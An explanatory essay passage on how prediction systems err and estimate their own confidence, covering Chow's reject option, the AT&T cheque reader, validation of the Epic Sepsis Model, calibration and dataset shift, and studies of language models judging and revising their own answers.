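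*Learning Internal Representations* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a systematic method that became known as backpropagation. Rumelhart and colleagues noted that David Parker and Yann Le Cun had independently developed similar methods in 1985. The units respond smoothly instead of switching on and off, so a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. Training repeats a forward pass, a backward pass and a small change to every weight, a cycle still used to train language models. The error is half the sum of the squared differences between the outputs and their targets.

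Hidden units, which lie between the input and the output, have no desired response of their own, so the backward pass uses the output errors to work out how to correct them. Suppose a hidden unit feeds two output units, which simply add up their inputs, through weights of 0.5 and −0.2. The first output is 0.4 too low and the second is 0.1 too high. Raising the hidden unit's signal would raise the first output and lower the second, reducing both errors. Multiplying each output's error by the weight that leads to it and adding the results gives 0.5 × 0.4 + (−0.2) × (−0.1) = 0.22. The program uses this figure, together with how sharply the hidden unit responds to its own inputs, to correct the weights leading into that unit. It can then repeat the calculation for the layer before.

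Rosenblatt's guarantee doesn't carry over to these networks. Training can stop at a set of weights that no small change improves, even though much better weights exist. Rumelhart and colleagues relied on simulations to argue that the method still worked well on a wide range of tasks.

### From unknown truths to desired answers

These methods gave the word "error" a new use. An astronomer who measured a star's position ten times would get ten slightly different figures, and nobody could look up the true one. Campolo describes how nineteenth-century statisticians found order in such errors by treating them as a group. Errors in opposite directions tended to cancel out, so the average was usually close to the true position. The astronomer did not need to know what had caused each error.

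In Rosenblatt's approach, a person supplies the right response to each training example, and the machine learns only from its errors, which are used to adjust it. Campolo sees the word "desired" as a shift from uncertainty about the world towards a norm, since somebody has to decide what the machine ought to do.

This is a good account of training, but it applies less well to a machine in use. A bank uses a cheque reader to read amounts that nobody has typed in yet, so there is no desired response to compare with the machine's answer. As it was for the astronomer, the error is the difference between that answer and an unknown value.

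Engineers estimate a machine's error rate on new examples by testing it on examples kept out of training. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998), the main paper on the cheque reader, says that a machine's performance on its training examples is of little interest in itself. The error rate on new examples is usually higher, and the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*P*<sup>α</sup>, where *P* is the number of training examples and α is between 0.5 and 1. Doubling the number of training examples therefore closes between 29 and 50 per cent of the gap.

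### No specification for a 7

Nobody can state exactly what a handwritten 7 looks like, in the way the UNIVAC's designers could state what its adder should do. Some people put a bar through it, some curve the stem, and some make the top stroke so short that it looks like a 1. LeCun and colleagues thought this variety made it almost impossible to build an accurate reader entirely by hand.

Engineers have a collection of human-labelled images instead of a specification, and even the labels can be a matter of opinion. A program that reads a string of digits first has to separate them, and it sometimes cuts through the middle of a digit. LeCun and colleagues asked whether the right half of a 4 should then count as a 1 or as no character, and whether the right half of an 8 should count as a 3.

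A wrong reading therefore need not involve a fault. Even if the training worked as intended, every label was correct and every multiplication was exact, the program can still read a particular 7 as a 1 because it looks more like the 1s in the examples. Turing would have called this an error of conclusion, and a duplicate of the program would repeat it. However, the program can estimate how likely its answer is to be right and decline to answer if the chance is too low.

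### When it pays to decline

C. K. Chow, who worked for the office-machine company Burroughs, found the best rule for declining doubtful cases. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered machines that read characters spoiled by poor printing or equipment noise. His design had one channel for each character, another for rejection, and a network that compared the channels.

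The rule, known as the reject option, depends on the costs of the possible outcomes. Highleyman (1962), who credited Chow with the general solution, used a simple version in which all misreadings cost the same, a rejection costs less and a correct reading costs nothing. Suppose a misread digit costs 10 and a rejected one costs 1, because a person has to read it. If the most likely digit has probability *p* of being right, answering costs 10 × (1 − *p*) on average. Rejecting always costs 1, so answering is cheaper when *p* is more than 0.9. At exactly 0.9 the costs are equal, so the machine may as well answer.

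In general, the threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the cost of a rejection to the cost of an error. If an error costs 100 times as much as a rejection, the machine should answer only when *p* is at least 0.99. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the machine only has to determine whether *p* is above the threshold, not estimate its exact value.

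A hypothetical batch of 1,000 digits illustrates the trade-off between errors and rejections. The program gives its best answer a probability of 0.99 for 600 of them, 0.95 for 200, 0.8 for 100 and 0.5 for the last 100. If these probabilities were right, the four groups would contain 6, 10, 20 and 50 errors.

| Program answers if *p* is at least | Digits rejected | Errors | Errors among digits answered | Total cost |
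|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (always answers) | 0 | 86 | 8.6% | 860 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 36 | 4% | 460 |
| 0.9 | 200 | 16 | 2% | 360 |
| 0.97 | 400 | 6 | 1% | 460 |

Raising the threshold never increases errors, but preventing each further error tends to take more rejections. The first 100 rejections prevent 50 errors, the next 100 prevent 20, and the 200 after that prevent only 10. With these costs, 0.9 is the cheapest threshold, as the rule predicts.

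Hellman and Raviv (1970) showed in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* that the number of rejections also has a limit. At a threshold of 0.9, every rejected digit has more than a 10 per cent chance of being misread, so the cheque reader can't reject more than ten times as many digits as it would have misread without the reject option.

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, found that the error rate can be worked out from the rejections alone. In the example, raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 rejects another 100 digits, each with a 0.8 probability of having been read correctly, so the program must have been misreading about 20 of them. An engineer could add up such figures over all the thresholds to estimate the total number of errors without knowing the right answer for any digit.

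All of this requires the probabilities to be accurate. Suppose the program is overconfident, and only 80 per cent of the 200 digits it rates at 0.95 are right. That group then contains 40 errors instead of 10. With a threshold of 0.9, the total cost rises from 360 to 660, and rejecting the whole group would be cheaper. Chow's calculation from the rejections would still give 16 errors, when there are 46. Probabilities are called calibrated when they match the share of right answers, and checking this requires examples with known answers.

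*The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow assumed complete knowledge of probabilities that are usually unknown in real problems. It also cites Fumera and colleagues, who found that his rule performs poorly when estimates of these probabilities are far from the true values, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds could help if, for example, a program was overconfident about 1s but not about 8s.

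### The parts of the cheque reader

LeCun and his colleagues at AT&T Labs built their reader for banks, which spent a lot of time and money having people check the amounts on cheques. An American cheque gives the amount twice, once in numerals and once in words. For simplicity and speed, the program read only the numerals and did not use the words to check them.

It worked in five stages:

1. A field locator marked the parts of the cheque that might contain the amount. On a business cheque these could include the date, the cheque number and a printed limit such as "not to exceed".
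2. A segmenter cut each part into pieces of ink and listed the ways of grouping them into characters. To separate touching zeros, for example, it ran lines down from the top of the image and made them follow the edge of any ink they met.
3. A neural network called LeNet-5 compared each group of pieces with 95 printable characters and an extra class for rubbish.
4. A grammar removed every string of characters that was not a properly formed amount.
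5. The last stage chose the best of the remaining strings.

Most stages added a penalty to each possible reading, with larger penalties for readings that looked less likely, and the final stage chose the reading with the lowest total. The grammar was a first-order check. Like traditional checks of this kind, it could rule out a malformed amount, such as one with two decimal points, but not an amount that was well-formed but wrong, such as $10.00 on a cheque for $70.00.

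LeNet-5 applied the same small sets of weights at many positions in an image, so it could recognise a shape wherever it appeared. As a result, its 401,000 connections needed only about 90,000 adjustable weights. The researchers trained it by backpropagation on 500,000 images of characters, plus distorted copies, and then on characters cut from real cheques and labelled by hand. They also trained it to reject fragments from bad cuts. Then they put it into the complete reader and adjusted some of the weights again, using whole cheques labelled only with the correct amount.

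### How the program measured its confidence

The total penalty of the best reading is a poor measure of confidence, because a cheque in untidy handwriting may have a high penalty for every reading, including the right one. LeCun and colleagues therefore compared the best reading with other readings of the same cheque.

*Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, an earlier paper by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio on the same system, gives the calculation. The program converts each penalty into a score by raising *e*, about 2.718, to the power of minus the penalty, so a low penalty gives a high score. It then divides the score of the best reading by the total for all the grammatical readings. The table shows three imaginary cheques with two possible readings each.

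| Cheque | Penalty of best reading | Penalty of other reading | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neat, with a clear 7 | 1 | 4 | 95% |
| Neat, with a 7 that could be a 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Untidy, but only one reading makes sense | 6 | 10 | 98% |

The first two cheques have the same lowest penalty, but the reading of the first deserves much more confidence. The reading of the third deserves the most, despite its high penalty. The program rejected any cheque whose reading had a confidence below a chosen threshold.

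This score compares readings only with one another. If the segmenter has cut the amount so badly that the right reading isn't on the list, a wrong one can still score highly because the others are even worse. The rubbish class gave some protection by letting the network penalise badly formed characters.

### Tests, banks and rejected cheques

The bank considered a reader worth buying even if it read only half the cheques correctly, provided it misread no more than 1 per cent and left the other 49 per cent to human operators. The AT&T system was one of the first to reach this level on a realistic mixture of business and personal cheques. LeCun and colleagues also tested it on 646 business cheques that the program had classed as machine-printed, and compared it with their previous system.

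| Test | Correct | Wrong | Rejected | Wrong among cheques read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of business and personal cheques | 50% | 1% | 49% | 2.0% |
| Business cheques, previous system | 68% | 1% | 31% | 1.4% |
| Business cheques, new system | 82% | 1% | 17% | 1.2% |

The last column is calculated from the others. The error rate of 1 per cent is a share of all the cheques, including those the program declined to read, so about one in fifty of the amounts it read on the mixture was wrong. On the business cheques, 1 per cent is only six or seven errors, and another sample could easily have had half or twice as many. The fall in rejections from 31 to 17 per cent is much better established. The researchers attributed it mainly to a larger network with more training data, better use of the grammar, and a design that was easier to adjust.

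These figures also show why a bank would accept a machine that rejected half the cheques. At the threshold, it made one error for about every 51 cheques that nobody had to read. Leaving aside the price of the machine and the mistakes that people make, it saved money as long as an error cost less than 51 times as much as a manual reading. At the costs used earlier, 10 for an error and 1 for a rejection, 100 cheques would cost 59 with the machine and 100 without it.

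Chow's more general rule allows different errors to have different costs. A bank could use it to require more confidence for a $7,000 cheque than for a $7 one.

After an independent test in 1995 found the system better than other commercial readers, NCR, a maker of banking equipment, added it to its cheque-reading machines. Banks began to use it in June 1996. The 1998 paper gives the volume as millions of cheques a month in its introduction but millions a day elsewhere. The earlier paper also gives it as millions a month.

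The rejected cheques went to human operators, who now read mostly the ones that were hard for the machine. But the machine did not reject cheques that it misread with high confidence, and these errors went undetected unless somebody noticed them later. The customer was best placed to notice, since she knew what she had written.

### Selective prediction since then

Computer scientists now usually call this approach selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it from Chow's 1970 paper to current work on language models. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines the two quantities that researchers trade against each other. Coverage is the share of cases a system answers, and selective risk is its average loss on those cases. If every error counts as 1, selective risk is the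 error rate on the answered cases. On the mixed cheques, the AT&T reader had a coverage of 51 per cent and a selective risk of about 2 per cent.

Researchers can also compare a system with an ideal version that rejects only the answers it would get wrong. In the example with 1,000 digits, the program reads 914 correctly if it always answers. The ideal version would reject the other 86 and make no errors. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) calls the difference between the two the selective classification gap. Closing it requires the system to rank its answers better, which is a different task from getting more of them right.

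Many current methods no longer assume that the probabilities are accurate. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) describes a common procedure in which the system gives each answer a risk score and researchers try different cut-offs on questions with known answers. They choose the most permissive cut-off that keeps the observed error rate within a target, such as 1 per cent. The score only has to rank risky answers above safe ones, so an overconfident system can still work well.

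A low error rate on a small test set may be luck. If a system gets 100 answers out of 100 right, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per cent. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) therefore calculates an upper limit on the error rate at each cut-off and requires that limit to be at or below the target. This guarantees, with a chosen high probability, that the error rate stays within the target, provided later questions are like the ones used to set the cut-off. A bank that set its cut-off on typed business cheques would have no such guarantee for handwritten personal ones.

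## A hospital sepsis alarm that erred without breaking down

Hospitals often install prediction models that a supplier has developed using data from other hospitals' patients. One of the most widely used is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals installed. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment improves a patient's chances, but sepsis is hard to recognise in time. Karandeep Singh, a doctor and researcher at the University of Michigan, explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that it is often unclear during the illness whether a patient has sepsis, though people can be certain afterwards.

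### How the model scored a patient

The first version was a logistic regression. Like Rosenblatt's response unit, it multiplied each item of information by a weight and added up the results. It then converted the total into a score from 0 to 100, with higher scores for higher risk. Epic fitted the weights to data from 405,000 past patient encounters, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. In use, the model recalculated the score every 15 minutes from the patient's electronic record, including any antibiotics. Each hospital chose the score at which the software would alert staff. Epic recommended between 5 and 8, and Michigan's hospital chose 6.

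Epic could not observe sepsis directly, whereas the people who labelled characters for the cheque reader could see what was on the cheque. Epic counted patients as septic if their hospital had billed for sepsis, and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians miss cases. In his view, Epic had trained the model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it.

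### The test at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. They defined sepsis by combining official surveillance criteria with diagnosis codes supported by signs of inflammation and organ failure.

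Their main measure was the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC at Michigan was 0.63. Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

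The table converts the counts from Michigan into numbers per 1,000 stays, rounded so that they add up.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

The model flagged a third of the patients with sepsis, and only 12 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. In every 1,000 stays, it flagged 181, and 66 involved sepsis. Flagging 181 stays at random would have caught about 12 of those 66 cases, while the model caught about 22. Overall accuracy does not help in judging the model, because a device that never raised an alarm would have been correct for 934 of the 1,000 stays, compared with the model's 797.

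None of this required a fault in the software. A hospital that asked only whether the computer was operating properly, as English courts do, could have found nothing wrong.

Staff were already treating many of the patients the model flagged correctly. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about five per 1,000 stays. Staff would have had to examine 38 flagged patients to find each one whose treatment was late.

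### Epic's reply

Epic called the configuration in the study hypothetical. It said that a threshold of 6 was low and suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag many patients, and that hospitals had to tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model already missed 67 per cent of cases at 6 and would have missed more. The threshold also cannot explain the low AUC, which takes every possible threshold into account. Michigan's hospital was actually using 6, which was within the range that Epic recommended.

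Epic's better argument was that the model would probably have identified the 183 patients, who might otherwise have been missed. As with the cheque reader's reject rule, the right threshold depends on how bad a missed case is compared with a false alarm. If finding one late case is worth more than 38 examinations, the alerts are worth having, provided staff keep responding to them after so many false alarms.

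The company also cited a study of about 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4 per cent reduction in sepsis deaths, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The study compared periods before and after the alerts began, so other changes in care may have contributed.

Singh said that the two sides had defined sepsis and its onset differently, and he did not accuse Epic of getting its analysis wrong. Much of the gap between 0.63 and 0.83 may therefore come from the definitions each side used to judge the scores.

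### Predicting what doctors already suspect

The timing of a prediction matters as much as the definition of sepsis. Suppose a doctor suspects an infection at 10:00 and orders antibiotics. The order enters the patient's record and raises the model's score at 10:15. At 11:00 the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. A researcher who counts every prediction made before 11:00 will credit the model with 45 minutes' warning, although the score gave the doctor no new information. Researchers call this problem label leakage.

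In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured its effect in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan. They looked for the first sign that clinicians had begun to act on possible sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In about 85 per cent of sepsis cases, this sign came before the patient met the formal criteria.

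| Predictions counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before clinicians began to act | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The result in the last row is slightly worse than a coin toss. It may slightly understate the model's ability, because a patient's record contains less information so early in a stay and a doctor may order a lactate test without suspecting sepsis. But an alarm is most useful in this period.

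Singh was an author of both Michigan studies, but the model also performed poorly at other hospitals. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the first version in two county emergency departments in Texas (*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, 2024). It flagged 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases, 7.6 per cent of its alerts were right, and the median warning time was zero minutes. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

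### The second version

In 2022, Epic released a new version that replaced the single weighted sum with many decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the ones before it, and let each hospital adjust the model to its own past patients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains that Epic also replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, a clinical definition based on suspected infection and failing organs.

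Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four American health systems after each had installed the new version. For comparison, they set the threshold at each health system so that the model flagged 60 per cent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
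|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version of the alarm did better than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

Most alerts were false even at MetroHealth in Cleveland, where the AUC was highest, because sepsis was rare there. Of every 1,000 encounters, 18 involved sepsis, and the model flagged 11 of those. It also wrongly flagged 4 per cent of the rest, or about 40.

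The 60 per cent figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and before a blood count was available, because the new version cannot give reliable scores that early without one. These patients made up 30 per cent of all cases at Michigan. With them included, the model flagged about 42 per cent of Michigan's sepsis cases in time.

In the table, an alert counts as right if sepsis develops at any later point in the stay, but a nurse deciding what to do now needs a figure for the next few hours. Staff would have to respond to between 21 and 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that develops within twelve hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint, found a similar contrast. The new version's AUC was 0.86 when the researchers judged each patient once, and 0.62 when they judged every prediction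 separately.

By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

### Calibration

The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients. A doctor who sees a risk of 40 per cent also needs to know whether the model is calibrated, meaning that about 40 in 100 patients given that risk develop sepsis. Suppose a model divides 1,000 patients into three groups, and two hospitals have the same proportion of patients in each group but different rates of sepsis.

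| Stated risk | Patients | Cases expected | Cases at hospital A | Cases at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 14 | 14 | 7 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| 40% | 100 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 74 | 74 | 37 |

The model is perfectly calibrated at hospital A. At hospital B it ranks the groups correctly, but its risk estimates are twice the true rates. The estimates are too high by 1, 5 and 20 percentage points. The average gap, weighted by the number of patients in each group, is 3.7 points, and is called the expected calibration error. Hospital B could correct the model by halving every estimate, but only after collecting enough outcomes of its own to discover the problem.

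Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. A model that gave every patient at hospital A a risk of 7.4 per cent would be perfectly calibrated but could not help anyone choose whom to examine. Wong and colleagues found in 2021 that the first Epic model was poor at both ranking and calibration at Michigan.

More powerful models are not necessarily better calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo et al., 2017) found that newer networks were more accurate than older ones but tended to be overconfident. Dividing a network's raw scores by a single number, fitted on examples with known answers, removed most of the overconfidence. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) tested networks on changed data, such as blurred images. Their confidence became less reliable as the change grew, even if the researchers had corrected it on the original data.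 Averaging several separately trained networks generally worked best but did not prevent the decline.

The guarantees researchers proposed in 2026 for systems that decline to answer have this limit too, and hospitals have no general way to avoid it. After finding such different results at their four sites, Wong and colleagues advised each hospital to test the second version on its own patients.

### The month the alerts became too many

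In April 2020, three to four weeks after Michigan's hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient, nurses reported that the sepsis model was raising too many alerts, and the hospital turned the alerts off. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) attributed the problem to distribution shift, a difference between the data a system learned from and the data it is used on. According to the paper, the pandemic had fundamentally changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis.

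Later that year, Wong, Cao and colleagues counted the alerts in four health systems, including Michigan's (*Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, 2021). They compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, from 10,159 to 6,634, but daily alerts rose by 43 per cent, from 953 to 1,363.

These figures support the nurses' reports of more alerts, but they do not show that more of the alerts were wrong, because the researchers did not measure accuracy. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and some of the extra alerts may have been right. To separate these possibilities, suppose a model has learned that 20 per cent of patients with a fever have bacterial sepsis.

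| Situation | Patients with a fever | With bacterial sepsis | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual month | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Sicker patients | 200 | 40 | 20% |
| New virus | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| Better prevention of infection | 100 | 10 | 10% |

A drift detector compares recent inputs or alert rates with earlier ones and sounds an alarm if they differ too much. It doesn't require diagnoses, so it can work within days. A detector that counted fevers would sound an alarm for both the sicker patients and the new virus, even though the model's estimate is still right for the sicker patients. It would not sound an alarm in the last situation, where the number of fevers is normal but the estimate is twice the true risk.

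Many less dramatic changes can make a model less accurate. Finlayson and colleagues list new laboratory tests, software updates that alter the definition of a variable, and mergers that bring in different patients. Higher payments for treating sepsis have also led hospitals to record more of it. For each kind of change, the letter recommends statistical monitoring and an easy way for clinicians to report their doubts. At Michigan, the nurses' reports led the hospital to act.

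### When an alert changes the answer

A hospital needs true outcomes to determine whether a model has become less accurate, and these take time to collect. At Michigan's rate of 66 sepsis cases per 1,000 stays, a hospital would need about 1,500 stays to collect 100 cases, which would take five months at 300 stays a month. Even then, its estimate of the share of cases the model flags could easily be 9 percentage points too high or too low.

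An effective alarm can also appear less accurate than it is, because it changes the outcomes that people later use to judge it. Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would develop sepsis without further treatment, and misses another 10 who develop it. It is right about 40 per cent of the patients it flags and finds 80 per cent of the cases. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent sepsis in 20 of the 40. The records then contain 20 cases among the 100 flagged patients and 10 among the rest, so the model appears to be right about only 20 per cent of the patients it flags and to find only 67 per cent of the cases.

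In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) show in simulations that this effect grows as a model becomes more successful, and warn that it could lead a hospital to abandon a good model. Hiding the alerts for randomly chosen patients would give a fair comparison, but it could deny those patients help that is now part of normal care.

The preprint proposes adding back the cases that treatment prevented. In the example, (20 + 20) / 100 restores the true 40 per cent. Nobody can observe these cases, so a hospital has to estimate them from the treatment's effect and from how much more often doctors give it once the alerts begin. The method works well in the simulations, but it assumes the hospital has accounted for every important difference between treated and untreated patients, which no data can confirm. It also allows only one prediction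 per patient or stay, so it does not yet suit a model that recalculates its score every 15 minutes.

Treatment can also make a model look better than it is. Sepsis-3 defines suspected infection partly by the cultures and antibiotics that doctors order. If an alert prompts a doctor to order them for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, the records may show the patient as septic and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledged that this could have inflated the second version's results. They thought a large effect unlikely because the rate of sepsis had not changed at any site and the old version had already been raising alerts there.

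### Legal duties to keep watching

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Under its guidance on changes to AI models, a manufacturer can submit a plan describing future modifications, how it will test them and their expected effects. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time, but should document them. The plan deals with changes the manufacturer makes, but a pandemic can make a model less accurate even if no one has modified it.

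*Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a study by Dolin and colleagues in which only about 9 per cent of FDA-approved healthcare models had a plan for surveillance after release. *SMART*, a proposed format for documenting clinical AI, gives an example of a plan in which the hospital reviews calibration and the AUC for different patient groups every quarter. The hospital tests the model again if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the frequency of the condition shifts by more than 10 per cent. Successful treatment could cause either change.

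The European Union's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform for as long as they are in use. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review. The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

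## Language models asked to judge their own answers

A hospital can eventually check a sepsis alarm against what happened to the patient. But people who ask a language model a question usually want to know at once whether the answer is right, and they often have nothing to check it against. Researchers have therefore tested whether the model can judge its own answers.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token and picks one, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. The probabilities describe which text is likely to come next, so a popular misconception can have a high probability.

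### Three ways to estimate confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This compares the answer with what the model learned in training, which is also where the answer came from.

Another method is to ask the model the same question several times and count how often the answers match. This compares the answers only with one another, as people once compared the figures of two human computers.

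Researchers can also read the model's activations, the numbers the network calculates while it processes a text, instead of its words. They record the activations for many questions with known answers and fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to separate right answers from wrong ones. The probe then classifies a new answer by comparing its activations with those earlier cases.

Suppose somebody asks a model when a small bridge opened. If the training text hardly mentions the bridge, the model may give six different years in ten attempts, and the disagreement suggests that its answers are unreliable. But if a popular web page misprinted the year, the model may give the same wrong year ten times and state 95 per cent confidence. A probe may miss this error too, because the model's activations may resemble those for a fact it learned correctly.

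### Asking a model whether its answer is true

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested models with 800 million to 52 billion weights at the AI company Anthropic. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the largest models were well calibrated. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. The models could compare the listed options but were poor at recognising when all of them were wrong.

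For open questions, the researchers put the model's answer into a new prompt, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability the model assigned to "true". This probability was typically close to 50 per cent without worked examples in the prompt, but became reasonably well calibrated with twenty. The largest model's answers were right far more often when it gave them a probability above 50 per cent than they were overall.

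Models judged their own short answers better when they were also shown their other attempts at the question. In one example, a model had named the third American president five times, giving Thomas Jefferson twice and James Monroe, John Adams and George Washington once each. It was then shown all five answers and asked to judge Monroe. Seeing other attempts helped less with computer programs and worked solutions to maths problems. Models of every size also judged answers from smaller models more accurately than their own, probably because a model tends to rate its own mistakes as plausible.

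The researchers then trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. Each model answered every training question 30 times. If 20 answers were right, the researchers added the question to the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The table gives the largest model's AUC for distinguishing questions it usually gets right from those it usually gets wrong.

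| Type of question | Trained on trivia only | Trained on the first four types |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Completing a story | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Writing short programs | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training on trivia carried over well to arithmetic but poorly to stories and word problems, and calibration on the new types of question was often bad. A user with an unusual question would therefore get the least reliable estimate.

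It was also unclear whether the score reflected the model's knowledge or just the general difficulty of the question. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different texts. Each model was slightly better at predicting its own success than the other model's.

### Revising an answer without help

A model that can often recognise a wrong answer might also be able to correct it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer for problems, and then answer again using the review. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

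| Model and test | First answer | After one revision | After two revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Llama 2, school maths | 62.0 | 43.5 | 36.5 |

GPT-4 and Llama 2 answered only 200 questions per test, so GPT-4's drop in maths accuracy amounts to 13 questions. But accuracy also fell with the other prompts the researchers tried. In the common-sense test, the wrong options often looked relevant, and asking GPT-3.5 to look for problems may have led it to choose one of those options.

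Earlier studies had found that revision helped. Huang and colleagues traced the gains to the experimenters' use of the correct answers to decide when the program should stop revising. Under this rule, GPT-3.5's score on a test of common-sense questions rose from 75.8 to 89.7 per cent. Even replacing answers with random guesses would raise the score, because only wrong answers would be replaced. In another study, the first prompt had left out instructions that were included in the request for a revision. When the first prompt contained the full instructions, the first attempt scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

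Revising an accurate model's answers can introduce many more errors than it can correct. GPT-4 answered 191 of the 200 maths questions correctly at first. A review that corrected three of the nine wrong answers would still lower the total if it made more than three (about 1.6 per cent) of the 191 right answers wrong.

Voting worked better than criticism. On the full maths test, a version of GPT-3.5 got 76.7 per cent right with one answer, 82.5 per cent with a majority vote among three, and 88.2 per cent with nine. When three copies of the model debated their answers, which also took nine responses, they got 83.0 per cent right. A vote cannot correct the answer to a question that the model usually gets wrong, for the same reason that extra program versions did not help with very hard inputs.

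These results are for models from 2023. A 2024 paper took the opposite position in its title, *Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*. That year, Kumar and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs, to train models to correct themselves, according to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025). Developers have since used similar training to make models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so models can now do some of the checking before the user sees anything.

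*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model DeepSeek-V3, asked ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, always answered 2 or 3. A vote among those answers would have chosen a wrong number. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spelled out the word, checked each letter and correctly answered 1. Spelling it out probably helped because models receive the word as four tokens, D, EEP, SEE and K. It gives the model separate letters to count, which a request to look again at the answer 3 does not.

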